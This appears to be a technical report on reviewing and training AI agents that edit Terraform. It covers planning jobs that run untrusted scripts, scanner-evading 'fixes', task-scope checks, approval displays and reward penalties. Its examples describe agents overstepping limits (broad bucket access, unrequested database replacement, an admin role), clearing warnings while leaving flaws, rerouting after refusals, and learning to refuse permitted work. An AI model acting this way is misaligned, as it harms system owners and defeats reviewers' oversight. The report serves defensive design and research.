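A provider can predict which settings will change, but the cloud company may still refuse to make the changes. Suppose a plan replaces the shop's web server with a different type of machine. Terraform deletes the old server, and then AWS refuses to create the new one because the account has reached its limit for that type. The shop is offline, and Terraform doesn't bring the old server back.

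A change can also take effect days after the apply finishes. By default, the AWS provider delays some database changes until the next weekly maintenance window. An apply that moves the reports database to a larger machine might finish successfully on Tuesday, but the database could go down for the move on Sunday night. The plan lists this change as an update in place, and it scored 0 points under the rule for scoring deletions.

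Providers can also cause false alarms. If the code attaches a disk to a server through a separate resource, a later plan may list the disk as something added outside Terraform. The message usually disappears after another apply.

### Traffic and cost

A plan lists settings but doesn't predict how they will affect users. If an agent points an online shop's load balancer at a new server group that is still empty, the plan shows one update, with no deletions and no new access, but every visitor will get an error. The team could catch this by trying the change in a test environment or by sending a small share of visitors to the new group first.

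Costs can be just as hard to predict from a plan. If an agent raises the maximum size of an auto-scaling group from 10 servers to 100, the plan shows one update. The bill may stay the same for months, until a faulty program or a flood of requests makes the group grow. A cost-estimation tool can look up the price of each server, but the plan doesn't show how many the group will use.

Saving the plan to a file helps mainly with changes that happen after the review:

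| Limit | Does a saved plan file remove it? |
|---|---|
| Values known only after the apply | No |
| Effects of scripts and functions | No |
| Incorrect state when Terraform made the plan | No |
| Later edits to the Terraform code or its variables | Yes |
| Later changes to the state | Yes, because Terraform refuses the file |
| Later changes made outside Terraform | Partly: it adds no new actions, but the approved ones may have become harmful |
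| Refusals, delays and restarts by the cloud provider | No |
| Effects on traffic and cost | No |

### Planning can run code and read secrets

Making a plan changes none of the managed resources, so a team might let an agent plan freely, or automatically plan every pull request. But Terraform has to run provider plug-ins to make a plan, and the code determines which ones. The code can also contain data sources, which Terraform usually reads while planning. One type, `external`, runs a program:

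```hcl
data "external" "version" {
  program = ["bash", "./version.sh"]
}
```

If an agent adds this block to a pull request, the planning job runs `version.sh` before anyone has approved the change. The script can use any credentials the job has. An agent might add a harmful script because it read a web page or bug report in which an attacker had planted instructions.

Another data source, `http`, sends a web request. According to Checkov's index, the open-source scanner's rule CKV2_AWS_36 prevents Terraform from sending stored secrets to untrusted sites this way.

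The saved plan file, like its JSON version, can also contain readable passwords, as HashiCorp warns.

Planning can run code through `external` data sources and providers, so planning jobs need isolation. A team can run each job on a temporary machine with read-only credentials, approved providers and few outgoing network connections. It also helps to search the code for `external` data sources and unfamiliar providers before planning, since a text search doesn't execute anything. Isolation can't remove every secret, because the job has to read the Terraform state, which may contain passwords. The job's credentials also have to give it enough read access to produce an accurate plan.

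### Clearing a warning without removing the flaw

Checkov comes with more than 750 rules, and users can write their own. Some rules test a single setting, and others test how resources connect. A pass means the code satisfies the rules that ran, so it can still contain a flaw that no rule describes.

An agent whose task is to clear a warning may also satisfy a rule without removing the problem. Suppose a scanner objects that a policy lets a program read files from every storage bucket, and the agent makes this edit:

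```diff
-Resource: "*"
+Resource: "arn:aws:s3:::*"
```

The new line looks more specific, but it still covers every bucket. A rule that flags only a standalone asterisk would pass it. Alsaid and colleagues give a similar example for Kubernetes. An agent could delete `privileged: true` from a container and add the `SYS_ADMIN` capability, which restores much of the same power. A rule that tests only the `privileged` setting would pass this change.

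An agent can also tell the scanner to ignore the problem. According to Checkov's documentation, one way to suppress a policy is to add a comment in the Terraform code. The agent must not be able to edit the rules or their exceptions.

Some evidence suggests that apparent fixes are often poor. Alsaid and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Low, Cheh and Chen in which GPT-4 cleared 84.7% of Checkov's warnings. But 20.4% of those fixes either failed validation or didn't address the real misconfiguration.

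### What TerraProbe measured

*TerraProbe*, the June 2026 study by Alsaid and colleagues, tried to measure this gap for Terraform. It evaluated 96 repairs from each of its three older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of each model's repairs, 28 were to modules in which the researchers had planted a single flaw, and 68 were to real modules from public repositories. For each repair, the model received the whole file and one Checkov warning, and had one attempt at a minimal fix.

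Here are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the study's main model:

| Test | Repairs that passed, out of 96 |
|---|---|
| The targeted warning was gone | 80 (83.3%) |
| Checkov had no warnings of any kind | 10 (10.4%) |
| The file was valid Terraform | 87 (90.6%) |
| Terraform produced a plan | 38 (39.6%) |
| The researchers could compare the plan with the original's | 37 (38.5%) |

The fall from 83.3% to 10.4% can overstate the model's failures, because the prompt told it to fix one warning and leave unrelated resources alone. If a file started with six warnings, a perfect repair would leave five and fail the full scan. Counting new warnings is a fairer test. Among the 23 repairs to planted flaws that reached the plan comparison, 10 introduced at least one new warning. Even a correct repair can do this. An agent might fix missing access logs by adding a bucket for them, and the scanner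 might then flag the new bucket's settings.

The 39.6% figure partly reflects the test environment. Only 14 of the 68 real modules reached the plan comparison in the original setup, but 45 did when the researchers added supporting scaffolding. A missing plan therefore isn't good evidence of a bad repair, which also matters to anyone who hopes to train agents on plan results.

People then reviewed the repairs whose plans the researchers could compare:

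| Group | Reviewed | Flaw removed | Flaw left in place despite passing the checks | Warning still present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 23 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Real modules, original setup | 14 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Real modules, modified setup | 31 | 28 | 0 | 3 |

The paper's main claim comes from the second row. The paper calls these ten repairs "deceptive fixes", although the researchers found no evidence that the model meant to deceive anyone. For the other two models, reviewers put nine and eight of 14 repairs in this category.

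The third row gives reason to doubt that 71.4% (10 of 14) is a general rate. Since 14 and 31 add up to 45, the 31 modules in that row are probably additional ones that could produce a plan only in the modified setup. If so, reviewers judged that 10 of 45 repairs, or 22%, left the flaw in place. The ten cases were also very alike, since nine involved the same Checkov rule, CKV2_AWS_11.

No repair in the study was applied, so even those with plans judged correct might have failed or caused an outage on a live system.

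### The rule behind nine of the ten cases

Alsaid and colleagues describe CKV2_AWS_11 as a rule against IAM policies that grant access to every resource. They say the models moved the asterisk to a part of the policy that the rule doesn't examine, leaving access as broad as before.

But Checkov's own policy index lists CKV2_AWS_11 as a different rule, in a file named `VPCHasFlowLog.yaml`. It requires private networks on AWS to have flow logs, which record the traffic going in and out. The documentation for a commercial scanner, Palo Alto Networks' *AWS VPC Flow Logs not enabled misconfiguration detected in code*, describes what appears to be the same rule and rates the problem as low severity, while *TerraProbe* rates its nine cases high or critical. Checkov does have rules against policies that allow access to every resource, numbered CKV_AWS_355 and CKV_AWS_356.

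The tenth case has the same problem. The paper describes CKV_DIO_2 as a check for placeholder credentials, but according to Checkov's index, it checks that a server hosted on DigitalOcean specifies an SSH key for remote login.

In all ten cases, the flaw the reviewers say survived isn't the one the named rule tests for. The researchers may have recorded the wrong rule numbers, in which case the broad policies could be real and the repairs as bad as the paper says.

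Another possibility is that the numbers are right and the reviewers applied the wrong test. To clear a warning about missing flow logs, a model has to add a flow log. Palo Alto Networks' recommended fix includes an IAM role for it, and a model might create that role with a policy covering every resource. The paper defines the rule's purpose as preventing such policies, so a reviewer following that definition would conclude that the flaw had survived, when the repair had actually turned on the missing logs and introduced a separate problem. This would fit the finding that nine of the ten repairs set off a new Checkov warning. However, it conflicts with the paper's description of the broad policies as already present in the original code. The stored files and model outputs could show whether the repairs introduced them.

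Until someone checks the reviewers' judgments, *TerraProbe* doesn't provide a usable estimate of how often models clear a warning but leave the flaw in place. Similar results across three models don't make the estimate usable, because the same reviewers judged all three using the same instructions. Nor does agreement among the reviewers, since they could all have applied the same mistaken definition.

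Some of the paper's other figures need correcting. It reports that 80.0% of GPT-4o's nine "deceptive" repairs and 85.7% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's eight introduced new warnings, but neither percentage gives a whole number of repairs. The paper recommends treating new warnings as a sign of a deceptive fix, partly because they were more common among the "deceptive" repairs than among correct repairs to planted flaws. It calls this difference statistically significant, but the p-value of 0.015 is above the paper's own threshold of 0.01.

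### The proposed plan filter

Alsaid and colleagues also propose a short program to catch surviving wildcards. It reads the plan in JSON and works roughly like this:

```
for each IAM policy in the plan:
    read the policy's text after the change
    count the statements whose resource is "*"

if the total is above 0:
    hold the change for review
```

The filter looks only at the final text and never reads the `before` value, so it can't distinguish a wildcard that the agent added from one that was already there. That makes sense for a repair that was supposed to remove every wildcard, but the paper recommends the filter for any pipeline that accepts repairs written by a language model, where this is a serious weakness.

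Reading the filter's code suggests that it would give these results, assuming that the plan has no other wildcards:

| Edit | Filter's count | Does access widen? |
|---|---|---|
| Change a server's tag while an old policy has a wildcard | 1 | No |
| Remove one of two allow statements with wildcards | 1 | No, it narrows |
| Add a deny statement that covers every resource | 1 | No |
| Add an allow statement with a wildcard to a policy that also names a new encryption key | 0 | Yes |
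| Let anyone read a storage bucket by editing the bucket's own policy | 0 | Yes |

The first edit raises an alarm because the plan's JSON also includes resources that Terraform won't change. If a company had one old wildcard policy, every plan that included it would need a review, and people would soon stop taking the alarm seriously. The encryption key edit passes because the policy's text is unknown until the apply, and the filter treats an unknown policy as an empty one. The last edit passes because the filter checks only resource types whose names contain `aws_iam_`, which excludes bucket policies.

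The paper infers from its descriptions of the nine wildcard cases that the filter catches all of them. One case involves a "bucket policy", which the filter would miss if the term means a policy attached to the bucket itself. The paper also doesn't report how often the filter would flag a correct repair.

A better filter would count wildcards before and after the change, report only the new ones, and ignore deny statements. It would also fail any policy whose text is unknown. It would still miss `arn:aws:s3:::*`, but comparing the requests that the old and new policies allow could catch it.

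## How can a requested change be told from one that exceeds the task?

A check has to compare a dangerous change with the task to tell whether it is unauthorised. Without that comparison, it can find every new permission and planned deletion in a pull request but can't tell whether anybody wanted them. Anthropic met this problem when it built auto mode, a Claude Code feature in which a second model approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a version that saw only the agent's actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it also blocked things users had plainly asked for.

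### Comparing what a change does with what the task allows

The check should cover every effect of the proposed edit that the task does not allow. If the edit lacks an effect that the task allows, the agent left part of the job undone.

Sometimes the check can't determine a change's effect, for example because a policy's text won't be available until Terraform applies the change. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that returns a separate verdict, "unknown", when evidence is missing. The tested version blocked unknown actions as well as violations.

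The result of the check also depends on how literally the request is interpreted. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could look up private data, such as bank records. It counted a lookup as exceeding the task if it used a tool outside the smallest set that the user's words required. An agent asked for an account balance, for example, exceeded its task if it also fetched recent transactions. People judged 340 of these extra lookups and found 71.2% unwanted, 17.0% neutral and 11.8% wanted. The unwanted share was 93.3% for precise requests (based on only 30 lookups) and 63.9% for vague ones. A literal interpretation therefore raises some false alarms, mostly when the request is vague. It still seems the better starting point for infrastructure, because having to answer an unnecessary question is much less harmful than losing a database.

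### A reporting job and one storage bucket

Suppose Priya, who runs a company's reports, asks an agent to "let the nightly reporting job read the files in the `sales-exports` bucket". The agent submits this pull request, shown here in shorthand:

```diff
 # The reporting job's policy
+allow   s3:*          every bucket
+allow   kms:Decrypt   the sales-exports key

 # The module for the reports database
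-version = "3.5.0"
+version = "4.0.0"

 # The reporting job's tags
+Purpose = "reporting"
```

The Terraform plan also closes firewall port 8080, which a colleague had opened by hand. The plan for the code without the agent's edit closes it too, so this change comes from drift and doesn't belong in E.

| Effect | In E? | In A? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The job can read files in `sales-exports` | Yes | Yes | Accept |
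| The job can decrypt those files | Yes | Not stated, but needed | Ask Priya |
| The job can read every other bucket | Yes | No | Reject |
| The job can change or delete files in every bucket | Yes | No | Reject |
| Terraform replaces the reports database with an empty one | Yes | No | Send to the database's owner |
| The job has a new tag | Yes | No | Accept |
| The firewall closes port 8080 | No | No | Send to the firewall's owner |

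The check can reject the broad storage access without involving a person, because a narrower policy would be enough for the task. It returns the pull request to the agent with the reason, and the agent can replace the first line with `s3:GetObject` on `sales-exports/*`.

The job would fail without the decryption permission, even though it looks like an extra. When a bucket's files are encrypted with a key from AWS's key management service, AWS requires permission both to fetch the file and to use the key. Priya may not have known that, so the check should refer the permission to her for approval. A team that sees this case often could add a rule that accepts the permission whenever the task includes reading the bucket.

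The database module's new version turns on encryption by default, which forces the replacement. The agent may have had a reason to upgrade, such as a security fix, but Priya didn't mention the database in the request. The agent should move the upgrade to a separate pull request for the database's owner to decide on.

The tag is outside A too, but asking about every harmless extra would waste people's time, so the team can keep a list of effects it always accepts. Some AWS policies grant access based on a resource's tags, so the check should confirm that no policy uses this tag.

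Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case with a mismatch like the one in the storage policy. Claude's task was to set up read-only access to billing, but it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and auto mode blocked the attempt.

An agent may resubmit a rejected change in another form. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. This agent might replace "every bucket" with a list of all 50 buckets. The check has to run on each revision, and a person should step in if the agent keeps failing it. Auto mode brings in a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

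Terraform's hosted service can handle most of this routing. A team could use a hard mandatory rule for rejections and a soft mandatory rule for changes that need human review. According to HashiCorp's *Manage policies and policy sets in HCP Terraform*, administrators can let project and workspace managers override soft mandatory failures. No enforcement level sends a question to the requester, so the team would have to build that step itself, perhaps as a pull request comment.

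The team shouldn't let the agent decide when to ask questions. In the experiment by Ji and colleagues, agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but hardly more when the request involved a shared or production system.

### Where the allowed set can come from

A is usually harder to obtain than E, because the request may be a single sentence. Two cases show how the possible sources of A go wrong. In the first, the task needed the decryption permission, but Priya didn't mention it. In the second, months later, she asks an agent to "retire the old reporting setup" and wants the old database deleted too.

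| Source of A | Decryption permission | Wanted deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Fields that the requester fills in | Flagged, unless Priya knew about the encryption | Allowed if she named the database, otherwise flagged |
| Resource ownership | Flagged if another team owns the key | Allowed, but so is deleting her team's live database |
| Past changes of the same kind | Allowed if earlier jobs received it | Probably flagged, because deletions are rare |
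| A model's reading of the request | Allowed only if the model learns that the files are encrypted | Depends on whether the model takes "retire" to include deletion |

A request form could ask who needs access, to what, for which action, and whether the agent may delete anything. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) compares the change requests that companies already use to a specification for an agent. The answers have to be exact. When Zhang and colleagues gave agents a list of exactly the tools they needed, the agents made almost no extra calls. When the list included spare tools, extra calls rose roughly in proportion to the number of spare tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests pre-approved templates for common tasks. A template for reading a bucket could include the decryption permission, so the requester wouldn't need to know about it.

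Ownership is easy to look up but too coarse to use alone. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) compares ways of limiting an agent, using 600 written tasks from an invented company. Restricting the agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the permissions it would otherwise hold, weighted by risk. Adding a model that read each task raised this to 84.4%. Both figures also count permissions that the agent needed and lost, so they overstate the benefit.

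Past changes for similar requests can reveal needs that people forget to mention, but they also reflect bad habits. A check based on the overly broad policies in Yeboah-Duako and Datta's study would treat excess access as normal.

**A model's reading.** Noyan tested two models on 100 of the tasks. A small model trained for the purpose allowed too much on 23% and too little on 21%. Claude Haiku 4.5 allowed too much on 42% and too little on 11%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system must allow too little on fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90, meaning that roughly nine in ten of the permissions it granted were needed. Neither model met this standard at any setting.

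Anthropic's classifier has a similar weakness. In tests reported in the company's auto mode article, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded its task. In the cases it missed, it usually detected the danger but wrongly concluded that something the user had said covered the action. Auto mode also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without a classifier check, so an edit to a Terraform file there would need a separate review.

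The model that reads the request shouldn't be the agent under review. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that an attacker who manipulated such an agent could also get it to authorise itself. Anthropic gives its classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions but removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a wrong decision.

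A sensible combination is to use the form for the target and any deletions, and ownership as an outer limit. Fixed rules can add technically necessary permissions, and a model can suggest questions but not approve anything. The scope also has to be open to revision, because *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that the authority a task requires may change as the agent discovers new steps. The agent can then ask for an addition and include the error message or documentation that explains why it is needed.

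### How many flags would 1,000 pull requests produce?

The rates that Barrak and colleagues found on GitHub, pooled across disclosed and undisclosed agents, give a rough estimate that about 129 of 1,000 agent pull requests would broaden permissions and 37 might destroy a stateful resource. The second number is tentative. If no request does both, 166 of the 1,000 deserve a flag.

Everything else in this calculation is an assumption:

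- The detector flags 90% of the 166 and, by mistake, 5% of the 834.
- One in ten of the 166 exceeds its task. Nobody has measured this share.
- Comparing E with A clears 80% of the correctly flagged changes that were within the task, but also wrongly clears 20% of those that exceeded it.
- The comparison clears none of the detector's false alarms.

The detector then raises 191 flags, of which 149 are correct and 42 are false alarms. Of the 149, about 134 are within the task and 15 exceed it. The comparison leaves 27 of the 134 and 12 of the 15, so with the false alarms a person has 81 flags to review. About 17 requests exceeded their task in total, so the two checks together miss five.

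The detector's false-alarm rate makes a large difference:

| False-alarm rate (assumed) | Flags without the comparison | Flags with it | Flags that exceed the task, after the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 157 | 47 | 12 |
| 5% | 191 | 81 | 12 |
| 20% | 316 | 206 | 12 |

At ten minutes per flag, the 5% case takes about 32 hours without the comparison and 13.5 hours with it. At a 20% false-alarm rate, a reviewer would have to check 206 flags to find the same 12 problems.

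### What the 93% approval rate means

Anthropic's auto mode article reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and the company's August 2026 announcement puts the figure at 97%. These rates aren't enough to show that people approve carelessly, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 194 of the 206 flags (94%) in the last row of the table.

An experiment in the August announcement provides better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. It still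 recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

Unnecessary flags waste time and probably make people less likely to notice flags on dangerous changes. This is a reason to return changes that clearly exceed the task to the agent automatically, and to ask people to review only those that need their judgement. Users in Anthropic's data rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that people don't approve everything by reflex, although plans may need more correction than single commands.

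Reducing the number of prompts isn't enough to help people catch overreach. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent. Some decided on each action individually, while others first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as deleting things. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of overreach that people blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower with rules than without. The people using rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. A company form that lets requesters answer "ask me later" about deletions may have the same result.

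### What to show the reviewer

An approval prompt is hard to judge if it shows a command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found uninformative prompts in 31 of them. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could do anything. A prompt to approve `terraform apply` has the same problem.

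Hossain and colleagues tested how much better information helps. They had 80 volunteers approve or deny an agent's proposed actions in office tasks, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| Display | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
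| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 points could be due to chance. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions, so the display can't replace automatic rejection.

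The researchers recommend showing the user's original words, the exact action, its combined consequence and evidence that the reviewer can check. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing whether the action is reversible. For the reports database, the owner might see this:

```
Request:      "Let the nightly reporting job read the files in
              the sales-exports bucket." (Priya)
Change:       Reports database module, version 3.5.0 to 4.0.0
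Effect:       Terraform deletes the reports database and creates
              an empty one.
Why flagged:  The request doesn't mention this database.
Recovery:     The last snapshot is from 02:00 today. Anything
              added since then would be lost.
Evidence:     Plan entry "delete, create", caused by
              storage_encrypted
Not known:    Whether programs outside this repository use it
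```

A program, rather than the agent, should fill in these lines from the plan, the original request and the cloud provider's records, because a mistaken agent could describe the upgrade as routine maintenance.

The effect may also depend on earlier changes. Suppose a previous pull request let the reporting job write files to a bucket that the company shares with a partner. Priya's request is reasonable too, but the two permissions together let the job copy sales data to the partner. Hossain and colleagues designed their monitor for this kind of problem. It records which files an agent has read and what the agent made from them, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations in their tests. A long chain of steps may still be hard to explain to a person. When a violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with the full log and the same number with the combined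 effect stated.

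## How can these checks supply labels and rewards for training agents?

A reviewer who finds an excess permission has to send the pull request back. If a developer ran the same checks during training, the model might learn to propose fewer such changes. Researchers have trained models to write better Terraform and to use less authority in a terminal, but no published study appears to train an agent on labels that identify effects outside its task using Terraform plans and policy comparisons. The pipeline described here is a design whose parts have mostly been tried separately.

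### From an edit to a label

Take Priya's request to let the nightly reporting job read the files in `sales-exports`. One training attempt could go like this:

1. A program builds a sandbox, an isolated test environment, with the reporting job, several buckets, a database with rows in it, and Terraform state that lists them all. Without that state, no plan could contain a deletion.
2. The task's author lists the allowed effects, here reading the bucket's files and decrypting them.
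3. The agent receives the request and the code, but not the list, and submits an edit.
4. A program makes Terraform plans with and without the edit, and compares the requests that the old and new policies allow.
5. It labels each effect as within the task, outside it or unknown, then applies the edit and runs the reporting job to see whether it works.
6. It resets the sandbox for the next attempt.

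If the agent calls the cloud directly, there is no plan to read, so the program has to compare the live resources before and after the calls, much as Ji and colleagues did in their benchmark.

The allowed list is easier to get for training than in a real review, because the task writer knows what it was meant to include, though the writer can still get it wrong. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) reports that researchers reviewed 458 policy checks from a Terraform benchmark and had to correct 117 that contained errors or were too strict. Some accepted only the solution in the answer key, and training on checks like these would penalize correct edits.

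Training also needs a rule for cases where the label is unknown. *AliyunConsoleAgent* (2026) trains an agent in a real cloud console and counts an attempt only if two automated judges agree on its score. On 308 attempts that experts had labelled, the pair was right 96.7% of the time, versus 91.9% for a single judge. An infrastructure pipeline could likewise leave out any edit whose effects it can't determine.

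The simplest use of the labels is to filter examples. The developer keeps the attempts in which the job worked and the edit did nothing beyond the task, and trains the model to imitate them. The developer can also use the labels to build preference pairs. For example, two edits might both let the job read the bucket, but one grants `s3:GetObject` on `sales-exports` and the other grants `s3:*` on every bucket. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the narrower edit. Both edits in a pair should work, or the model may learn to prefer edits that leave the job broken.

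The labels can also be used for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training favours those that score well. An attempt gets a reward if its edit works and a penalty if it affects anything outside the task.

### What researchers have trained on so far

Jana, Davidson and colleagues (2026), in *TerraFormer*, did train models on a reward that comes partly from Terraform plans:

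| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| The file is not valid Terraform | 0 |
| The file is valid, but Terraform can't make a plan | 0.5 |
| Terraform makes a plan | 1, plus the share of the task's rules that the plan passes |

The rules test whether the plan contains what the prompt asked for. Training with this reward, along with ordinary training on examples, raised a 14-billion-parameter model's share of correct edits to existing code from 35.5% to 55.1%. But the reward formula has no term for deletions or for access beyond the request. An edit that created the requested bucket and also opened every other bucket could score the full 2, unless a rule forbade it. While preparing the training data, the researchers also let a model remove whole resources to get a plan to succeed. This is harmless in code nobody has applied, but on a live system it would delete the resources.

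The closest match to the task comparison comes from outside Terraform. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model on terminal commands and calls to outside services. They score each action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority: changing data, running code, reaching external systems, reading secrets, affecting many things at once, and leaving lasting changes. Each task has a sufficient level for each kind, and only the excess counts:

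```
excess = max(authority used − authority needed, 0)
```

If a task needs 0.3 for changing data and the agent uses 0.8, the excess is 0.5. Using less than the task needs doesn't offset an excess elsewhere. A program scores each action twice, from the command before it runs and from what changed afterwards, and keeps the higher score. An attempt that the sandbox blocks therefore still counts against the agent.

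After training on 1,500 tasks, the agent succeeded without excess authority in 98.5% of attempts, up from 64.4%. Most of that gain came from finishing more tasks, since the share of attempts that succeeded with excess authority fell only from 4.56% to 0.79%. The researchers chose this training run as the best of three using some of the same test tasks. The other two runs reached about 86% on those tasks.

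On a benchmark by other researchers, the trained model used unnecessary privileges in 45.0% of cases, almost the same as the 45.2% before training. The rate fell to 38.1% only after 400 further training tasks, half of them modelled on that benchmark. An agent trained to avoid unnecessary privileges in a terminal may therefore need separate training for Terraform.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built that benchmark in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. It offers agents several tools that can each do the job, some with much broader powers. They found that training a model to refuse harmful requests isn't a substitute for training it to show restraint in choosing tools. After refusal training, one model's score for carrying out harmful requests fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of unnecessarily powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training that rewarded the narrower tools worked better,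 reducing another model's use of unnecessarily powerful ones from 64.9% to 27.0%. Agents also tended to switch to broader tools after temporary errors, so a training sandbox should include such errors, for example a timeout that a retry would fix.

### How large must the penalty be?

Suppose a working reporting job earns 1 and a broken one earns 0. Narrow edits work 60% of the time, because the agent often forgets the decryption permission, and over-broad edits work 95% of the time. (These rates are invented.) The average rewards are:

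```
narrow edit:   0.60
broad edit:    0.95 − (chance of detection × penalty)
```

If the check detects every broad edit, a penalty of 0.20 leaves the broad edit with a reward of 0.75, so training still favours it. The penalty has to exceed 0.35 to change that. It has to exceed 0.70 if the check detects only half of the broad edits, and 1.75 if it detects one in five.

The same calculation is worth doing for any published reward. Tu and Tu give 0.60 for success and subtract 0.20 times an excess score. The narrow edit would average 0.36 and the broad one 0.37, with an excess score of 1 and ignoring their other terms. They chose the weights by hand and didn't test very different ones.

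A bigger penalty makes up for missed detections only if the misses are random, and most misses in a plan or policy check are not. If the check never examines provisioner scripts, an agent that grants itself access through one is never penalised, so training will favour that route however large the penalty is. The developer has to extend the check to cover these scripts or keep them out of the sandbox.

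Making narrow edits succeed more often may be easier. If letting the agent read the error message and try again raises their success rate to 90%, the penalty only has to exceed 0.05 with full detection, or 0.10 with 50% detection.

Penalties also help when success alone gives the model nothing to learn from. Many current methods compare the reward for each attempt at a task with the average for a group of attempts at the same task. If four edits all work and each earns 1, none differs from the average, so the model learns nothing. If two of them lose 0.80 for being over-broad, the rewards are 1, 1, 0.20 and 0.20, with an average of 0.60, so training pushes the model towards the narrow edits and away from the broad ones.

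Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, tested this kind of reward on shell tasks, with a penalty for destructive commands such as dropping a database. Violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt. The model completed only about a tenth of the tasks with or without the penalty, so the result is weak evidence about capable agents. When Li and Shi removed the reward for success and kept only a penalty, the success rate fell to zero in every training run, because an agent that does nothing never breaks a rule. They advise penalising specific bad actions instead of a lack of progress, and pairing each penalty with credit for the compliant action.

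### False alarms and refusals

An agent can also avoid penalties by refusing the task, which earns 0. If the label came straight from a check for new access, without comparing the result with the request, every correct edit for Priya's request would fail because it adds access. With a penalty of 0.80, a narrow edit would average 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20, so the agent would learn to refuse permission changes.

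Comparing effects with the task removes most of these false alarms, but not all. If the check detects half of the broad edits, the penalty has to fall between two limits. Below the lower one, broad edits still pay best, and above the upper one, refusing beats a narrow edit:

| Narrow edits wrongly flagged | Penalty must exceed | Penalty must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | No limit |
| 10% | 0.88 | 6.00 |
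| 30% | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| 35% | 2.33 | 1.71 |

In the last row no penalty works, and the developer has to improve the check.

Harder tasks reach that point sooner. With 30% of narrow edits wrongly flagged, a penalty of 1.80 is just acceptable in this example. On a task where narrow edits work only 20% of the time, the same penalty gives them an average reward of −0.34, so the agent would learn to refuse. A developer who looks only at the number of violations would see an improvement. Developers can catch this problem by keeping a separate set of legitimate permission requests and counting how many the agent refuses.

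Refusing and asking a question should receive different rewards. Suppose a request says "delete the old database" and three databases fit. If deleting the right one scores 1 and deleting a wrong one scores −0.80, guessing averages 1/3 − (2/3 × 0.80) = −0.20, so an agent that can't ask would do best to refuse. If a simulated user can answer, the agent can ask, delete the right database and earn 1 minus a small penalty for the question, perhaps 0.05. When the request is clear, asking brings the same penalty without any benefit, so the agent has no reason to ask about everything.

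The user's answer should change the label. If the simulated Priya approves the decryption permission, it becomes part of the task. If she refuses, an agent that adds it anyway should receive the penalty. Tu and Tu instead add 0.10 when an agent correctly asks for human help, provided it has gathered evidence for the request.

### Why a failed plan is not a safe one

A pipeline based on plans can label an edit only if Terraform produces a plan. Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, give an idea of how often that happens, with results from May 2026. They had seven models write 510 Terraform files each from written descriptions:

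| Model | Valid files | Valid files with a plan | All files with a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 73.1% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 80.4% | 88.5% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 75.6% | 59.4% |
| WizardCoder 33B | 77.8% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 48.8% | 82.3% | 40.2% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 25.9% | 93.9% | 24.3% |
| Magicoder 7B | 21.2% | 75.9% | 16.1% |

Just under half of the 3,570 files produced a plan. Current models would probably do better, since several of those tested were already old, but the main cause of failure among valid files would still matter. Of the 413 valid files without a plan, 346 failed because a required variable had no value. Engineers often keep such values in a separate file, so many of these files might have worked in a real project.

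A failed plan doesn't show what the code would do. An agent might remove a database's block and, in the same edit, add a variable with no value. In the sandbox, Terraform stops with an error, so the check finds no deletion. In production, another file supplies the value, so the plan succeeds and includes deleting the database. Jana and colleagues' reward would give a valid file like this 0.5, regardless of what it would delete.

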